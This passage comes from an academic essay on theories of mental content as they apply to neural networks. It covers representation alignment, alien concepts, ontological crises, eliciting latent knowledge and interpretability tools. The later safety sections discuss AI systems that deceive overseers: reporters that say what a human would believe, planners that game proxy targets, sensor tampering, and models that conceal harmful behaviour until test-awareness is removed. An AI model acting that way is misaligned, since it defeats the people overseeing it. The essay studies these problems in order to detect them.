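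Pythia-1b and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current models, but the mathematical argument does not depend on their weakness, and larger networks have more directions for a mapping to combine. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studied more recent models and examined how well a linear probe trained in one setting, such as on red objects, works in another, such as on blue ones. In realistic settings, the directions for a concept seldom line up perfectly across contexts, which suggests that researchers still cannot assume that a probe will transfer to new cases. Removing some non-linear steps from the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 made the directions line up better and helped the probes generalise. The study did not test whether the models use the information that probes can read.

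### What experiments could settle about the snow unit

Suppose the engineers run all these tests on the original snow classifier. A probe reads snow from U without error and wolves with 90% accuracy. If the engineers hold U inactive, the classifier labels every animal "dog", and its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. If they copy U's value from one photograph to another, the label follows. An empty snowfield activates U, and a wolf on grass does not. Defenders of every theory can accept all of this, but they still disagree about what U represents:

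| Account | Content of U | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske and Fodor | snow | what U lawfully depends on |
| Neander | snow | what the mechanism that produces U has the function of responding to |
| Millikan and Shea | wolf | what explains the success of the labels that training preserved |
| Conceptual role | wolf, if effects count for more than causes | how the label depends on U |
| Ku | a pattern of pixels | whether the classifier reasons about the causes of its inputs |
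| Egan | snow or wolf | what the engineers want to explain |

Further experiments could narrow some of these disagreements. Testing the classifier on photographs of white sand would show whether U responds to snow or to any white ground. If the engineers added other labels, they could see whether later units use U as a sign of snow in general, which would matter to a role theorist. Experiments on training could also provide evidence about how the network developed that no test of the finished network can. The engineers could retrain the classifier with snow behind half of the wolves and half of the dogs, to check that the connection from U to "wolf" forms only when snow indicates wolves. In a language model, they could compare saved copies from different stages of training to see whether a state became stronger when it began to help the model give true answers.

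The choice between snow and a pattern of pixels is harder. The engineers could photograph snow at dusk, in sunshine and from the air. If these very different images all activated U, and snow was the only simple thing they had in common, "snow" would be a better description than any single pattern. But because the classifier receives only pixels, some long list of patterns will always fit the results equally well. Excluding the list requires a principle such as Lewis's preference for natural properties, or a theory that requires content to explain success in the world.

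Experiments also cannot settle the disagreement between Millikan and Neander, because the two can agree about every cause, every effect and everything about how the network was trained. The engineers would have to choose between the theories on other grounds, such as how well each explains mistakes in animals and people.

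## Whether machine concepts and human concepts match

The theorems about natural latents guarantee that two models' concepts match, but only under strict conditions, so researchers have to measure how closely the concepts of real networks match.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even when one network learns from images and another from text. The paper's explanation is that images and texts both come from the same world, so networks that model either well should approach the same statistical model of that world. The hypothesis is named after Plato, who thought that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

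We can't compare two networks unit by unit, because they may have different numbers of units in no particular order. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. They take a set of n captioned images, give the images to a vision network and the captions to a language network, and find the k nearest neighbours of each item in each network, meaning the other items with the most similar activations. If A(i) and B(i) are the two sets of neighbours of item i, the score is the average share of neighbours in common:

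score = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

Suppose k is 3, and the vision network's nearest neighbours for a photograph of a wolf are a husky, a fox and a coyote. If the language network's nearest neighbours for the caption are the fox, the coyote and a sheep, the networks have two neighbours in common, so this item scores 2/3.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image–caption pairs and compared the 10 nearest neighbours of each (k = 10). Unrelated networks would share about 10/1,023 of their neighbours, or 1%. The highest scores between vision and language networks were about 0.16, which is far above chance but means that even these networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. The main evidence for the hypothesis is therefore that more capable language models scored higher.

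### How much of the trend survives correction

Comparing nearest neighbours shows only whether two networks match locally. Both networks could place wolves near foxes, while one places wolves closer to sheep than to sledges and the other does the reverse. A global measure called *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the two networks' similarities between all pairs of inputs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways larger networks can get higher scores without agreeing more. The first is width. Random points in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated sets of them look alike. For pure noise in d dimensions, the usual CKA score for n inputs is roughly d/(d + n). With eight times as many dimensions as inputs, it would be about 0.89. The activations of real networks vary in far fewer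 directions than noise does, so the inflation is smaller. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 32-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 768 chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each image has a random one, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They then set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffled analyses would exceed. If this threshold is 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

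They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely agreement followed the language model's capability:

| Measure | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (global) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (global) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (local) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence of convergence on the distances between inputs. They say this refines the original hypothesis rather than refutes it. The original evidence also depended less on the global measure than the table might suggest. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues' own remark that CKA showed only "a very weak trend of alignment".

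The correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the highest score expected by chance across all layers rises with the number of dimensions in which a network's activations effectively vary. Subtracting this chance score can therefore hide a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and global agreement from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from each model's activations alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the correction did not reverse the trend. They consider global convergence an open question.

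Local agreement also depends on what fraction of the items count as neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of image–caption pairs from 1,024 to a million, and the share of common neighbours among the ten nearest fell sharply. However, ten items are 1% of 1,024 but only 0.001% of a million. Shi and colleagues found that the share stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the number of items. The networks seem to group photographs of wolves together, but to differ in which of a thousand wolf photographs they place closest to each other.

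The language models in Gröger and colleagues' main comparison, such as BLOOM and LLaMA, are years behind current ones, so the results don't show how similar today's networks are. The statistical problems, however, affect any network.

### Why agreement does not fix content

Landau and Keren distinguish two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. On the modest reading, networks approach a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. On the stronger reading, networks are learning the structure of reality. Landau and Keren think Huh and colleagues invite the stronger reading by comparing the hypothesis to a realist view of scientific progress. They argue that alignment between networks supports at most the modest reading, because it does not show what a state represents or when the state is wrong.

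In the snow-unit case, suppose one network has a single unit that responds only to snow and another has a single unit that responds only to wolves. On the original 1,000 photographs, the two units agree 900 times and disagree 100 times, so their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For single units, CKA is the square of the correlation, or 0.64. The networks score well above zero even though one detects snow and the other detects wolves. If half of the wolves and half of the dogs had appeared in snow, the score would have been 0. The score therefore depends on the test photographs as well as on the networks.

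Even perfect agreement would not show that two systems' concepts have the same content. The two snow classifiers with identical weights but different training labels would score 1 on every measure, yet on Millikan's theory their units differ in content. Landau and Keren's conclusion seems right, but the measurements are still useful, because someone who already knows what one network's states are about can use alignment as evidence of what another's are about.

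### Translating without a dictionary

A more demanding test is to match two networks' representations without being told which inputs correspond. Rishi Jha and colleagues tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Two models usually give the same sentence quite different lists.

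The program vec2vec learns to translate between two models' text embeddings without being given any pairs of embeddings of the same text. It translates each model's embeddings into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the translations from real embeddings, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that the second network can't distinguish. It also learns to recover the original embedding after translating it there and back, and to keep the embeddings of similar texts close together.

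In the best cases, the translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the target model's own embeddings of the same texts, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The program also matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without a mistake. This is strong evidence that text models share a detailed structure. It is consistent with Gröger and colleagues' results, because they compared text models with image models, which have much less in common.

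Søgaard uses an older result of this kind, the alignment of word representations from two languages such as English and German, to argue that language models have more than inferential meaning. Early methods needed a few dozen known translations as a start, and later ones could extract a dictionary without any. The argument runs:

1. If language models learned only syntax and inferential relations, unsupervised dictionary extraction would be impossible.
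2. It is possible.
3. So language models have learned something more, which Søgaard calls weak reference.

The second premise is true, with limits. In 2018 Mareike Hartmann, Yova Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard asked why even two sets of English word representations were so hard to align when different algorithms had produced them. The match evidently depends on how the models learn as well as on what the words mean.

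The first premise seems false. A program could link 1,000 meaningless symbols in an irregular pattern and write long sequences by moving from one symbol to another linked to it. A second program could use the same pattern with different symbols. Models trained on the two sets of sequences could learn the same relations. As long as no two symbols in either program had the same place in the pattern, we could match the symbols and write a dictionary, although none of them refers to anything. Extracting a dictionary requires a structural correspondence between the two languages, and inferential relations can provide one.

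Søgaard could argue instead that the best explanation for the similar structures of English and German is that both languages describe the same world. This argument is more convincing, and it gives a good reason to think that the models carry information about the world. But a model can carry information about wolves without referring to them, and the similarity could also come from habits that English and German speakers share.

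Alignment with vision models is better evidence, because photographs connect a vision model's states to wolves. Søgaard cites work by Jiaang Li and colleagues that aligned language and vision models with very little supervision. He argues that the match is more than a resemblance noticed by researchers. He appeals to Shea's requirement that a correspondence explain a system's success, and points out that models whose structure matches the world better also perform better. However, more training data could improve both the match and the performance. A better test would disturb the structure of a model's representations while changing as little else as possible, and check whether the model's answers about the world got worse.

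### Agreement through human-made data

Different networks might learn similar concepts because people produced the data for all of them. People choose what to photograph, usually put it in the middle of the picture, and write captions about whatever interested them. Most image collections contain many more pictures of dogs than of dust particles. A vision model and a language model could therefore both learn to group things as people do, even if other ways of grouping them would work just as well.

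The two explanations overlap, since photographs of wolves depend on both wolves and photographers. They probably also apply to different concepts. Many vision networks learn to detect edges, and edges are an efficient way to describe almost any image of solid objects, whoever took it. Weeds, by contrast, have little in common except that gardeners don't want them, so a network would be unlikely to group them unless its data reflected what gardeners want. "Wolf" is closer to "edge" than "weed" is, because wolves share ancestry, anatomy and behaviour, but where people draw the line between wolves and dogs partly reflects human interests.

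Even if human-made data explains the agreement, the agreement is still good evidence that current models have many human concepts. It would be much weaker evidence about a model that learned from something else.

Most of these studies compare machines with other machines, so they only indirectly show whether machines share human concepts. Some researchers compare models with recordings of brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict, for example, that larger models and models trained on both images and text should match brain recordings better. Søgaard thinks studies of this kind have found real similarities, but acknowledges that poor performance measures weakened some earlier ones. Even a good match would not rule out the rival explanation, because human brains also produced the training text.

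### Concepts that people lack

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have contents that no human language expresses. Suppose people in a region are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else. It identifies one crucial factor and picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure as examples. The factor might be an unknown disease, which we could name. But it might instead cut across all our categories, so that we would not know what kind of thing to look for.

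Cappelen and Dever also describe stranger cases. An AI system that makes maps might keep changing its methods until its maps contained nothing like names or predicates. A language model might produce ordinary English sentences whose contents are more like rules for adjusting probabilities and are neither true nor false.

They think we could still deal with such a system in two ways. One is *bridging*, finding a human concept that resembles or overlaps with the machine's. The other is *integration*, adopting the machine's concept. We could, for example, introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever makes the system's red light flash. If the word is only short for that description, we have learned nothing new. We want it to mean the property itself, just as "elm" means elms even for people who rely on experts to identify them. Cappelen and Dever doubt that we can assume this, because relying on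 an expert may involve respecting the expert's knowledge, and a machine may not know anything.

A machine's states might also get their content from different kinds of facts than people's states do. Cappelen and Dever call this alien metasemantics. They accept that not just any facts can give a state content. If someone claims that a pet rock means "it is snowing" because of where its quartz crystals are, we should ask how the crystals could do anything that content does, such as help to explain an action. They propose to judge an unfamiliar theory of content by whether it gives content a suitable role. If even that role differs between people and machines, they propose to look for something shared at a still higher level.

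In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund doubts that we need this series of levels. A general theory of content should cover every possible system, and theories for people or for machines would be special cases of it. The Swampman case already shows that a theory based on evolution might hold for all actual people and still not be general. This seems right, at least for a reductive account, which is supposed to state one condition for having a given content, whatever system has it.

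Eklund separates a strange vocabulary from a strange structure. Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue" is an example of strange vocabulary. It applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. A machine could have many predicates like this, and they might be too odd for people to learn, but they would still apply to some things and not to others. Eklund reserves the word "alien" for languages that lack predicates or truth conditions altogether.

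Clear examples of such languages are hard to find. A language in which every sentence is a pair of names, such as "Socrates Plato", looks alien, but if the pair means that Socrates is identical to Plato, only the notation is unfamiliar. Eklund still believes that structurally alien languages are possible, mainly because no argument against them succeeds, and adds that a machine whose language processing differs greatly from ours might develop one. That view is reasonable, but neither Eklund nor Cappelen and Dever provide evidence that any existing system has alien content. Concepts like grue are a more immediate concern, since a network needs only an unusual boundary between its categories to have one.

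### Teaching people a machine's concepts

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that probes could still detect many human chess concepts in its activations. This suggests that machines can acquire human concepts without human-made data, although people did invent the rules of chess.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack. They searched for directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if examples of the corresponding concept helped another network learn to choose AlphaZero's moves, and if the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

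Four leading grandmasters tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four improved. With so few players, some of the improvement could have come from practice. It is also unclear whether the grandmasters acquired AlphaZero's concepts or human ones that lead to similar moves, which Cappelen and Dever would count as bridging. Still, the result suggests that people can learn some machine concepts that are new to them. Because the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, we can infer little from the study about how many others are unteachable.

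John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose a more general way to share concepts in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and suggest coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for precise human concepts that machines need to learn. To teach a language model a new word, they add it to the model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. In their demonstrations, including one new word in a request made the model give longer answers, and including another made its answers more varied.

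This is a practical way to control a model, but people already have the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstrations don't show that they could learn an unfamiliar machine concept in the same way. The disjunction problem also applies to the new word. If all the long answers in the training examples were also more formal, the word could mean "long", "formal" or both, and we would need more examples to find out which.

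### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train networks on data that people did not select, such as recordings from fixed cameras running day and night in a forest, or images and sounds that robots collect themselves. Researchers could then compare these networks with ordinary ones on the same new inputs, using shuffled data to correct for chance. The agreement should largely remain if the structure of the world explains it, but fall if human-made data does, most of all for concepts like "weed". Other sensors would make the test stronger, because people design cameras to record the light that people see. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines the related question of whether networks that learn to predict the effects of actions also converge.

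The choice of test inputs matters as much as the training data. To tell a snow detector from a wolf detector, researchers would need images of wolves on grass, empty snowfields and other combinations that are rare in ordinary datasets. They could also try *model stitching*, connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checking whether the combined network still works. Unlike a similarity score, this would test whether one network can use the other's representations.

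To find concepts that people lack, researchers could look for states that improve a network's predictions but no combination of human concepts reproduces. They could then try to teach those concepts to people, as Schut and colleagues did, and test the learners on new cases where the machine's concept and the closest human one give different answers. If the learners gave the machine's answers, this would suggest that they had acquired its concept and not just a similar one. Repeated failure would be some evidence that people can't learn the concept, though a poor teaching method could produce the same result.

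## What AI safety needs from a theory of content

An engineer who knows that snow activates U can predict that the classifier will label a husky on a ski slope "wolf", whether U means "snow" or "wolf". Engineers can make predictions like this without a theory of content, but two other safety tasks seem to require more than prediction: giving a system a goal that concerns the outside world, and finding out what a system has worked out when people can't check the answer themselves.

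### When a system replaces its model of the world

Suppose programmers tell a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the motion of atoms. If the machine later adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined, it may no longer be clear which states of the world satisfy its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this problem an *ontological crisis*.

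De Blanc assumed that the goal is a utility function U, which gives a number to each state in the machine's old model. To carry the goal over, we need a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φ(o | n) is the probability with which the new state n counts as the old state o. The utility of a new state is then an average:

U′(n) = Σ φ(o | n) U(o),

where the sum runs over all the old states.

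In an invented example, a farm robot decides which animals to let into a field of sheep. Its old model contains only dogs, with a utility of 10, and wolves, with a utility of 0. Its new model contains wild wolves, tame wolves and feral dogs. One map goes mainly by the animal's ancestry and the other mainly by its behaviour:

| New state | Ancestry map: probability of "dog" | Utility | Behaviour map: probability of "dog" | Utility |
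|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild wolf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tame wolf | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Feral dog | 0.9 | 9 | 0.2 | 2 |

The robot prefers feral dogs to tame wolves under the ancestry map, but reverses that ranking under the behaviour map. The original utility function is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which ranking is right.

De Blanc proposed choosing φ, together with a second map from old states to new ones, so that each model can be used to approximate the other. To test a pair of maps, we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's direct prediction. We do the same in the other direction, and also compare the two models' predicted sensor readings. The best maps have the smallest total mismatch.

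De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best maps from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, so the agent still aimed for the right end. That is sensible, but the case is easy because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. If its goal had been the second place from the left, the new middle place would have received a utility of about 0.5, because the map splits it almost equally between the two old inner places.

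For the farm robot, the result would depend on the sensors. The method should favour the behaviour map if they mainly detect bites, and may favour the ancestry map if they mainly detect ear shape. Neither kind of sensor detects what the farmer wanted. De Blanc also considered defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep the same form when the model changes. He rejected this because programmers care about the world, and an agent whose goal concerns only its readings may tamper with the sensors.

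We might learn from a theory of content what "dog" meant in the old model, but this would not be enough either. Even if it meant "animal with dog ancestry", a farmer who wants the sheep to survive should still choose the behaviour map. To choose well, we need to know why the farmer preferred dogs.

### Values that depend on a person's own model

The same difficulty arises when a machine tries to help a person whose model of the world differs from its own. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, represents the person as choosing an action a that maximises

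E[u(X) | a],

the expected value of a utility function u. The variables X belong to the person's own model, and most of them are latent variables, such as the health of a tree or the happiness of a stranger, rather than the light that reaches the person's eyes.

People usually want these variables to have good values in reality, not just to believe that they do. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if they will never find out. But a person may also want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear how a machine should act on that desire.

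Wentworth argues that the machine therefore faces a dilemma. The person's model may make bad predictions, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to the variables the person cares about. The *pointers problem* is to work out what in the world, if anything, those variables correspond to.

Predicting the person's behaviour perfectly would not solve this. Choices depend on what people think will happen, so they reveal little about how much someone values the happiness of people they cannot affect. Wentworth also imagines an AI that learns by asking someone to rank pictures of possible worlds. The person gives low ranks to pictures of news reports about mass graves, but does not notice killings that no picture shows. The AI could conclude that the person objects mainly to publicity about the killings. The rankings fit both that conclusion and an objection to the killings themselves,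 but the two would lead the AI to act very differently.

A commenter on the post objected that we should not look for a general method of matching models and impose it on people. The commenter argued that what to do about ghosts depends on what the person would want on learning that there are none, and that people already have experience revising their values when something they cared about turns out not to exist. This is a convincing reply to any method that relies only on the structure of the two models. On this view, we would ask the farmer about tame wolves. But the machine would still have to interpret the farmer's answer, and the farmer's preference about how to revise a goal also has content.

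### Directing an AI's search at one of its concepts

Wentworth has proposed using a machine's own concepts to give it a goal. The plan in Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for a suitable target, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the process inside the AI that searches for ways to achieve goals.
3. Rewire that process so that it searches for ways to achieve the target.

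The plan assumes that the AI has concepts that match the ones people care about, which is why Wentworth studies natural latents. It also assumes that the AI has a general search process that can pursue many different goals. If both assumptions hold, the plan avoids the *inner alignment problem*, the risk that training gives a system a different goal from the one its developers intended, because the developers would set the goal directly.

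Choosing the right target would still be difficult. Wentworth expects developers would often have to combine several of the AI's concepts into a target instead of finding one that fits. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He also considers the plan too fragile for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous and a target could lose its meaning when the AI changes its model of the world.

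Commenters mainly questioned the second assumption. A good chess program combines search with rules of thumb for judging which positions lead to a win. If its goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames and most of those rules would be useless. An AI that developers redirected to a new goal might therefore be much less capable than one that had learned to pursue that goal from the start.

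Wentworth replied that a general search process can produce its own rules of thumb. For example, someone looking for a way through a maze can measure the distance to the exit as if there were no walls and use that as a guide, wherever the exit is. He also pointed out that people take on very different tasks at work without learning each one from scratch. These examples make flexible search plausible, but they don't show that a trained network keeps it in a separate part that developers could rewire.

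The first step also depends on what it means to find a concept. Suppose a conservation agency wants more wolves, and its engineers direct a planning system to make U active. The planner could succeed by making artificial snow, because an empty snowfield also activates U. On Millikan's theory, U means "wolf" in the original classifier, so the engineers could identify its content correctly by that standard and still choose a bad target. Knowing about the snowfield would have warned them. When engineers use a state as a target, what the state responds to matters more than why training preserved it.

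A search also makes small mismatches more dangerous. Snow and wolves appear together in 90% of the original photographs, but a planner searches for the easiest way to activate U, and producing snow may be much easier than increasing the number of wolves. Engineers checking a target therefore need to test it in situations the planner could create, however rare those situations are in the training data.

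By the end of 2025, Wentworth still held to the plan, but he and Lorell had shifted their main effort from natural latents to finding the next part of the theory. One line of research starts from the environment and aims to identify which summaries of a physical system any good predictor would use. The other, which Wentworth and Lorell regard as much less developed, starts from trained networks and aims to find general laws about how they store the structure of their surroundings. Ideally, this second line would show how to locate concepts in a network without knowing beforehand which ones it contains.

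Critics doubt that such research would find the concepts that matter most. Love and humour may depend on how human minds work, and an AI with a different design might have no simple concept for them. The theorem about natural latents doesn't rule this out, because it covers only concepts that meet its conditions. Some critics also think a mind's values are spread throughout the mind, so giving it precise new ones would be almost as hard as building a new mind.

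### Questions that people cannot check

Developers might ask an AI what is going on instead of changing its goal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI contains a *predictor*, which works out what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and approve the ones in which the diamond looks safe. But some of the actions are too complicated for them to follow, and the diamond could look safe even though a thief has replaced it with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera.

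In such a case, the predictor must account for the tampering to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a *reporter*, an additional part of the network that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train it on simple cases where they know the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones.

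At least two kinds of reporter could give the right answers during training:

- *The direct translator* converts the predictor's model into human terms. The predictor may record what is at each point in space, for example, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The translator looks up where the diamond is and works out which description applies.
- *The human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

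If people are right about every training case, both reporters give the expected answers, so training doesn't favour the translator. If people make mistakes, training favours the simulator. Suppose they label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong. A perfect translator would match 9,950 of the labels, and a perfect simulator would match all of them. But only the translator would reveal that a thief had deceived the camera.

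The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the problem in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the main difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. One proposal is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter's answers could depend on the state without translating it if the reporter used the state only as a source of random numbers, to choose among the situations that a person watching the video would consider possible.

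Theories of content differ on these reporters much as they do on U. Training rewarded both reporters using the same labels, so a theory that bases content on why training preserved an answer might give "yes" the same content in each. A theory like Neander's can distinguish them, because one responds to the diamond's location and the other to what people would believe about it. The developers need to know which of these their reporter responds to, whatever content they assign to its answers.

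AI safety doesn't need a theory of content to resolve every kind of indeterminacy. Quine's puzzle about rabbits and rabbit parts is harmless here, because no thief can separate the diamond in the vault from its undetached parts. But a thief can take the diamond and leave its image on the screen, so the problem of distance, whether a state represents the diamond or the image, is a practical one. It matters which of two things a state represents or tracks when somebody's actions could separate them.

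### From concepts to beliefs and goals

As Chalmers argued using the example of earthquakes, a list of active concepts does not show whether a system expects an outcome or wants it. If "flood" is active in a system that controls a dam, the system might be trying to prevent a flood or planning to cause one.

Chalmers therefore proposes *thought logging*, recording all of a system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. For the dam, a log might show that at 9:14 the system gave a flood a probability of 0.7, and that at 9:15 it formed the goal of lowering the water. Chalmers presents this as a long-term aim and expects at least partial progress to be possible.

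To tell whether a system fears a flood or has it as a goal, engineers can look at how the state that represents a flood affects the system's choices. They could strengthen that state and observe the gates. If the system expects a flood and wants to avoid it, it should release water gradually. If the flood is its goal, it should keep the gates closed until the reservoir overflows. If it is only considering what would happen in a flood, it may do neither. Conceptual role theories are the most useful here, because a belief and a goal can have the same content.

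A single test might mislead, since the system could keep the gates closed for another reason, such as saving water for the summer. Engineers would have to vary the forecasts, costs and alternatives, and look for the combination of beliefs and goals that best explains all the results. This is a practical version of the interpretivist's method, except that engineers can also examine and alter the system's internal states.

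### Turning activations into words

Recent tools provide part of what a thought log would need. The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists the words that an activation makes a language model more likely to say, either immediately or later. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and measure how a small change to its activations would affect the final layer, at the current word and at later ones.
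2. Average these effects over a thousand texts. The result is a matrix J, which summarises the layer's usual influence.
3. Multiply a new activation h by J, and use the model's ordinary output step to turn Jh into a score for every word or part-word in its vocabulary.

Averaging matters because it separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in a particular text. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

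To check that the lens showed the right words, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". In tests across 14 categories, these swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

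Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly to be expected, because they defined the lens by its effect on the model's words. They therefore ran a second test, using activations recorded when they asked the model to talk about a concept. They split each activation into a part that the lens could describe and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. This is good evidence that the lens finds the part of an activation that controls what the model reports.

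Another check uses problems whose steps the researchers already know. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers, although neither number appeared in the copied text. They also examined models with known faults introduced by other training. The lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in one that had learned to write malicious code. These results are more convincing than the swaps because the words matched facts about the task or the training that the researchers could establish independently.

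A word from the lens still does not, by itself, give a whole proposition or the model's attitude towards it. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake", which might mean that the model thought it was in a test, that a document was forged, or that it was reading fiction. Removing such representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This shows that the representations affected its behaviour, and it supports the first reading.

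The lens also misses a great deal. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the part of the activations it describes never accounted for more than 10% of their variation. Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool. A safety team has good reason to investigate if "trick" appears, but the model might still be planning a trick in a form the lens cannot detect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful check on the method but does not test these conclusions about safety.

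### Testing a model's reports about itself

It might be simpler to ask a model what it is thinking. In 2025 Jack Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell when he had added a pattern representing some concept to their activations, and they had some success. Li Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's activations, showed the model some of the labelled examples, and found that it could predict the labels for new sentences.

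Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results do not yet establish introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. *Privileged access* requires a report to depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. *Second-order computation* requires the model to represent something about its own representations, for example that someone has altered one of them.

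Ji-An and colleagues' experiment does not meet the first condition. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the initial encoding of the input, before the model had processed it. These classifiers predicted one set of labels at least as well as the model did. In another test, Singh and colleagues shuffled the original labels before using them to choose a direction in the activations. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer matched any obvious feature of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

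They found the same problem in a study of conflicts between what a model had learned and the claims in its prompt. The model had to predict which of three groups a measure of the conflict fell into. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time on one version of the task. A classifier given only two names from the question, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about the conflict was right 50% of the time.

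Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition because the alteration is not in the input. But Singh and colleagues point out that an altered activation is also unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was unusual. They added a test in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without anyone directly altering its activations. Four open-weight models still often reported an alteration, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's original model, which is not available outside Anthropic, so this is stronger evidence about the experiment's design than about Claude's abilities.

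Gurnee and colleagues' version is harder to explain as a reaction to something odd. When they added the pattern for "lightning" while the model read a prompt, the model later named lightning as the thought it had detected. It did not mention lightning earlier in its answer, so the pattern had not made it say the word at every opportunity. But a process that names whichever concept is most active when the answer calls for one would produce the same report, and it need not represent anything about the model's own states.

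Singh and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. They argue that even if the rule were very reliable, it would not be self-monitoring, because one state can vary with another without being about it. On Dretske's original theory, the printed message would at least carry information about the alteration. Whether the rule is enough for introspection therefore depends on which theory of content is correct.

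For safety, the first condition seems more important. A report that anyone could predict from the prompt adds nothing to what an outside observer already knows. But if the simple rule reliably detected dangerous alterations and rarely confused them with odd prompts, engineers could use it as an alarm even if it represented nothing about itself. A model's assurance that it has no plan to deceive anyone would be harder to test. Engineers would need cases in which they knew such a plan existed, and would have to check that the report changed with the plan while the prompt stayed the same.

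### Where prediction is enough

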